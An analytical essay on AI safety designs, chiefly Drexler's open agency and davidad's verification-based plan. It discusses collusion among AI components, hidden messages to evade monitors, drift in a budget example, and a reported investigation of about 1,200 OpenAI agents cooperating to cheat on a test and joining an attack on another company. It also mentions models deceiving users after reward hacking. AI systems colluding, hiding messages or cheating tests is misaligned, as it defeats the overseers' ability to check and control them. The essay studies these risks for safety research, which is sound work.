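Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the best evidence so far for one of davidad's assumptions. Working with Theorem, a verification company, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs that feed data to the libraries, and show that each program will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on specified inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

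These results partly support the model-checking hypothesis, because they show that AI can do most of the work of finding proofs on a large scale. But they are about ordinary software, which has a structure that people designed, while davidad needs proofs about neural networks that make long series of decisions.

None of this supports the other three assumptions. The world-model in Anthropic's proofs covers a processor and an operating system, which engineers built and documented, whereas a model for preventing pandemics would have to cover pathogens and human behaviour. The specification is also easy to agree on, because nobody wants software to crash. And a program that processes one input and exits doesn't test whether a planner with decades to work will stop on time. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a blog post from another verification company, argue that as proofs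 become easier to produce, modelling and specification become the bottleneck. Davidad's plan was always most ambitious in those two areas.

### Davidad's change of view

Davidad designed the architecture for use with AI that nobody could trust. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, he and Vals discuss why davidad has become more optimistic. He had concluded from AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, that dangerous strategic ability could develop without any wisdom. He argues that language models are different because they learn from all of human literature before developers train them to pursue goals. He believes they are now probably "in the right basin", meaning that they will more likely than not settle on good values if they continue to reflect and improve themselves.

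Davidad put the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he called unacceptable. The Cognitive Revolution later reported an estimate below 5%, down from somewhere in the 70–79% range in 2022. He came to favour faster self-improvement by AI. In his view, openly available models are already close to very dangerous capabilities, so the world needs well-meaning AI to build defences quickly. He continues to work on formal verification because he trusts the best models to mean well but not to avoid mistakes, and because proofs help remove remaining deceptions.

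In their *Dialogue*, davidad disagreed with Gabriel Alfour, whose projects help people coordinate on slowing AI development. Davidad claimed that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models had grasped what it means to be good, beyond merely mirroring human values. Alfour replied that neither people nor AI had discovered a general concept of goodness, and that human morals fail badly outside familiar situations. He found Claude Opus very deceptive and expected giving it more power to go terribly. Davidad accepted that language models often try to deceive their users. He blamed training that had rewarded cheating on coding tasks, and believed he could see a more truthful tendency underneath.

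Alfour also questioned the evidence. Davidad had regained his confidence largely through conversations with language models, and Alfour argued that long exposure to any source changes the listener's judgement. He would give more weight to experiments that put models in realistic moral situations and record how they act. Davidad admitted that he would have avoided language models if he had cared only about protecting his judgement. In the later interview he said that he could not transfer his evidence to others, and warned them not to change their minds because of his conviction. Ivan Vendrov, who thinks davidad understands existential risk from AI better than almost anyone, found the change "quite strange and under-discussed".

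Alfour has the stronger position on the evidence, since private impressions are hard for other people to check. The two were closer on what to do with present models. Alfour said people should not use them in critical systems, and davidad replied that they definitely should not without formal verification.

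## Could the parts add up to one agent?

Drexler and davidad both divide the work among components, but the whole system could still pursue a persistent aim that nobody gave to any of its parts (emergent unified agency). This could happen through collusion, where components cooperate towards an end that their designers did not intend. In the drug programme, for example, a critic might recognise a dangerous plan and approve it anyway. A system can also drift slowly towards an aim without any cooperation, if the way people and critics choose plans keeps favouring the same thing. Collusion and drift need different defences, and some measures that hinder collusion make drift harder to notice.

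### When collusion is likely

Drexler's argument about collusion is older than the open agency model. Around 1990, Minsky urged him to publish it. He did so in his 2019 report, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints it. He assumes that every component may be superintelligent and willing to deceive people, and lists the conditions that would help or hinder collusion.

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
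|---|---|---|
| Number | there are few components | there are many |
| Defectors | the rest can succeed without them | one defector spoils the plan |
| Similarity | components share histories and objectives | their histories differ and their objectives conflict |
| Communication | any component can contact any other | information flows through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | components decide repeatedly and see what others did | each decides once and sees little |
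| Knowledge | all of them know these circumstances | they lack this shared knowledge |

Having more components gives the most protection when a conspiracy needs all of them. Suppose it needs all 20 components, and each would join with a probability of 90%. If they choose independently, the chance that all of them join is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they always make the same choice, the chance is 90%, and the extra components add no protection.

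Drexler claims that practical designs already tend towards the right-hand column. Developers want several proposers because competition improves the plans, and several critics because each may catch a different mistake. They limit communication to keep the system manageable. They also reuse fixed models, which give stable results and carry no memory from one decision to the next. A company might therefore get much of the protection without designing for it.

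A commenter objected that dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, since a rebel can find enough allies more easily in a large group. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that deliberate diversity among AI systems "can almost guarantee" that they fail to align with one another. The disagreement is mostly about the effect of defectors. A larger circle helps coup plotters because they need only enough supporters, but adding critics makes a dangerous plan harder to carry out if every critic must approve it. An open agency gets this protection only if a single critic's objection can stop a plan.

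### Yudkowsky's reply

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought people were unlikely to outwit 20 AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. If all 20 would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he expected them to find a way to cooperate. Each could model how the others probably think, and cooperate if it judged them likely enough to do the same. People could not join them, because they could not model the AI systems well enough to know which promises to believe.

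The systems could cooperate even if their goals differed. Another participant in the discussion described two systems that want to use the universe for unrelated purposes. Unless the systems cooperate, people will switch them off. Suppose each system values control of the universe at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they cooperate and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5, compared with 0 if they are switched off. The coin toss is worthless only if their goals are exact opposites, so that each values the other's victory at −1, since (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −1) = 0. Giving a designer and a critic opposed jobs does not make their goals exact opposites. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train such opposites with present methods.

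Others replied that systems with different goals would have no more reason to trust one another than to trust people. A system that was even partly on humanity's side might also report the others. Drexler thought Yudkowsky was treating intelligence as a kind of mind, when it could be a capacity that people apply to tasks. He said that dismissing a promising approach required "something like a theorem", not a general appeal to how clever the systems would be. He claimed only that some arrangements of highly capable systems would not collude, so an example of one that would collude could not refute him.

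Yudkowsky agreed that such arrangements must exist among all possible AI systems. He cared about whether developers could find one by training neural networks before someone built something worse. He found it plausible that fairly weak systems would fail to cooperate, but doubted that they could protect the world from stronger ones. He also saw a drawback in the checks, because an AI that looks for deception has to understand deception and think about other minds. He would have preferred an AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it begins to think about minds at all.

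Yudkowsky's argument depends on the components caring about what happens after their tasks end. A critic with no such preferences gains nothing from the coin toss. Drexler tries to build components without such preferences, but he concedes that a language model can act out an agent with its own goals, so developers cannot assume they have succeeded. He has shown that collusion is not inevitable, but not that a particular company's open agency will avoid it.

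Davidad took a position between Drexler and Yudkowsky. He found Drexler's case convincing, but thought that preventing collusion would take large ensembles and careful design. He agreed with Yudkowsky about unconstrained two-player games, where he expected the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems became superintelligent. One such game is debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Drexler's table supports the distinction, because a debate has only two players and they are often copies of the same model. In davidad's own design, the AI that guides the proof checker also has very little to collude with.

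### One model in every role

An open agency that uses one language model in every role may have many components, limited communication channels and no lasting memory, but its components are too similar. The proposer and the critic are each well placed to predict the other, because each can use its own likely behavior as a guide.

Adam Jermyn, another participant in the discussion, thought collusion between copies was reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it. He added that even different language models share a great deal of knowledge, because developers train them on much of the text ever written. For many roles, Drexler wanted different systems instead of copies. He also recommended treating copies as a single source of information for some purposes, so that ten approvals from copies of one model count as one. He suggested denying copies a shared clock, which would make it harder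 for them to coordinate the timing of their actions. He also suggested rerunning a copy from a saved state to see how it behaves when circumstances change.

Because copies share blind spots, they can also fail together without colluding. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that such a failure can look like success, because all the agents reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence. The managers then cannot tell a flawed plan from a sound one by counting approvals.

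Using models from several developers would help with both problems, though it is unclear how much. It would also give up some of the convenience that Drexler's claim about practical designs relies on. His point about engineering incentives holds better for the number of critics than for their diversity. Adding a critic takes little more than another prompt, but adding one with a really different history requires a second model, probably from a second supplier.

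*Giving AIs safe motivations*, published by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in August 2025, assesses open agency as one of three ways to make AI more transparent. Carlsmith uses the term broadly, for any attempt to build an understandable agent from parts that people cannot see inside, including a single model that writes out its reasoning. He compares the result to a corporation whose employees explain their plans in memos. The memos make the corporation more transparent only if they describe what actually drives its decisions.

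Carlsmith's main safety worry is that the parts themselves might seek power. They could hide messages in ordinary text or in a shared memory. They might also coordinate without messages by reasoning about how the other parts will probably reason, which is close to what Yudkowsky described. Possible remedies are to build the system from models too limited to plot, or to have software paraphrase each message before passing it on, which removes any code hidden in the wording. Paraphrasing doesn't prevent coordination without messages, so the similarity of the parts matters even when they can't exchange hidden messages.

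Carlsmith also expects open agency to become significantly more expensive than less transparent designs. He thinks it may sometimes be worth using anyway, and that even occasional access to expensive but trustworthy AI work could help researchers make other systems safe.

### Drift without a conspiracy

A long comment on Drexler's proposal argued that even if every component does its job honestly, the whole could still move in a direction nobody wants. A system has properties that its parts lack, and decent people can make up a company that behaves badly. People who understand every component therefore still have to understand what the components do together. The commenter also doubted that dividing an AI makes its goals easy to change, since corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts and can be very hard to redirect.

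Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a mechanism for this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave it.

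Critch applies the idea to an economy in which companies adopt AI managers because companies without them fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, until people can no longer control them and eventually cannot survive. Critch tells several versions of the story, which differ in whether companies automate management or engineering first and whether banks are bypassed or automate themselves. All of them end the same way because competition keeps replacing whatever is slow. Making one company's AI safe would leave that pressure in place, so Critch also wants to change the rules under which companies compete.

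One critic asked how companies whose AI served the shareholders could harm those shareholders. Drexler answered a question of this kind by pointing out that companies maximise the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting shareholders. For example, a shareholder can gain on paper from a company that poisons the shareholder's own town. The same problem can arise inside an open agency whenever people choose plans by a measure that only roughly matches what they want.

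### A budget that grows by 5%

A hypothetical company spends $10 million a quarter on its laboratories. Every quarter, the proposers submit three plans: one cuts spending by 5%, one leaves it unchanged and one raises it by 5%. The average proposed change is therefore zero. But more money buys more experiments, so the most expensive plan has slightly better expected results. The critics rank it highest and the managers approve it. After 20 quarters, the company spends about $26.5 million a quarter (1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times the original budget), although no component ever planned more than three months ahead.

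The growth comes entirely from selection. If the managers had picked plans at random, the expected budget after five years would still be $10 million. Even if the expensive plan wins only 60% of the time and the other two win 20% each, the budget grows by an expected 2% a quarter, or about 49% over the five years.

This process is robust in Critch's sense. A new proposer or critic would face the same comparison and probably make the same recommendation. If the managers cut the budget by a fifth, five more increases would restore it. From the outside, the company seems to be accumulating resources, much as instrumental convergence predicts for a unitary agent with a distant goal.

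The resemblance has limits. Critch advises against treating such processes as agents, and this one has no foresight, so it cannot prepare for an audit or behave well until the auditors leave. But selection could still come to favor plans that conceal the growth, even if no planner intends it. If the critics start rejecting visible increases, the plans that get through will include some with costs that the critics overlooked, such as a contract whose payments begin next year.

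Several of Drexler's safeguards could stop the growth, depending on how the company applies them:

- A fixed budget for the whole programme would end it. A limit on each quarterly plan would not, because the company sets a new limit every time it approves a plan.
- Monitors that compare spending with the current plan would find nothing wrong, since the plan includes the increase. They would have to compare it with the original budget.
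- Additional critics would help if some of them judged value for money. If all of them reward expected results, using different models makes little difference.
- The managers can always refuse. But each increase looks modest, and they may have come to depend on the results it buys.

Memory creates a conflict between the two kinds of defence. A critic that starts each task afresh cannot carry a scheme from one decision to the next, but it also cannot detect that a budget increase is the twentieth in a row. The company therefore needs at least one monitor with a lasting record, ideally one simple enough that nobody has to worry about its motives. For example, a spreadsheet could raise an alarm when spending passes 120% of the original budget, which would happen in the fourth quarter.

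That works because someone thought to track the budget. The same kind of selection might slowly increase the company's reliance on one supplier, or the share of plans that managers approve without reading, and a monitor that tracks only the budget would miss both.

Training could make the drift worse. One reader of Carlsmith's work compared an open agency to a neural network, which may scheme even though each of its weights is a harmless number. Checking each step separately might therefore miss a dangerous pattern across many steps. The reader advised against training all the components together on the final result. In the laboratory example, a company that trained its proposers on which plans had won would teach them to ask for more money. The average proposal would no longer be neutral, and the models would acquire a tendency that had existed only in the process.

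### Experiments and incidents

Researchers have begun to measure whether groups of language models act as more than a collection of individuals. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent chose a number, and the group won when the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, see one another's guesses or learn how many others were playing. After each round they were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too high" in the same way, the total drops too far and then swings back, so a group does better when its members respond differently from one another.

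Riedl ran 200 games with each of three prompts. One contained only the rules, another also gave each agent a personality, and the last added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. He then looked for synergy, which is information that several things carry together but not separately. When two switches control one light, for example, the position of either switch alone may tell you nothing about whether the light is on, while both positions together settle it. One of his tests used the score

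*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

Here *V* is the group's total error, *X*ₖ is how far agent *k*'s guess is from an equal share of the target, and *I* measures how much one quantity helps to predict another. A positive score means the group's current error predicts its next value better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up.

After correction for bias, the typical score was above zero with all three prompts. Only about 3.5% of the games were statistically significant individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so this finding depends on combining the games. The prompts had a clearer effect. The guesses of three agents reliably helped to predict the group's next error only when Riedl told agents to think about the others. Agents in those groups also settled into more distinct roles, but the groups did not win significantly more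 often.

The experiment bears on Drexler's condition about communication. The agents could not communicate directly, but a shared signal and repeated rounds were enough for some coordination, at least among copies of one model. A record of approved and rejected plans could give the proposers in an open agency a similar signal. However, Riedl gave the agents their target, so the study shows how a group can become more integrated, but not that it acquires an aim of its own. It also used a single game, and Riedl warns against reading synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought.

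An investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, described a more serious case. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation cooperated for days to cheat on a test. It also reported that some gave up their own runs to help the rest, and that about 700 joined an attack on another company.

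The setting was closer to a crowd of unitary agents than to an open agency. Each agent planned and carried out its own work, with no separate proposers or critics and no managers choosing between plans. Most of the activity came from a single internal model, and the agents were taking the same test, so a trick that helped one could help many others. They could also communicate and made decisions repeatedly. Nearly all the conditions in Drexler's table, apart from the number of agents, point to collusion here.

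Having 1,200 participants gave no protection, because the scheme did not need all of them. *Brief independent investigation* describes an agent that called the activity malicious and took no part, but the others could carry on without it. In an open agency, a critic with a veto could have stopped the plan by refusing in the same way.

The case also weakens any argument that assumes components are isolated. Drexler relies on limited communication channels, but OpenAI's agents had more ways to reach one another than OpenAI intended. Drexler also asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI, but some of these agents gave up their own results for the group. Penalties aimed at self-interested components may have little effect on copies that treat one another's success as their own.

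Neither case tests the slower kind of drift. Riedl's games ended when a group found its target, and the OpenAI agents had a common incentive from the start. To test for this drift directly, researchers could run the same open agency through many rounds of proposing and choosing, with honest components and no shared incentive. They would then measure whether its budget, suppliers or use of human review moved steadily in one direction.
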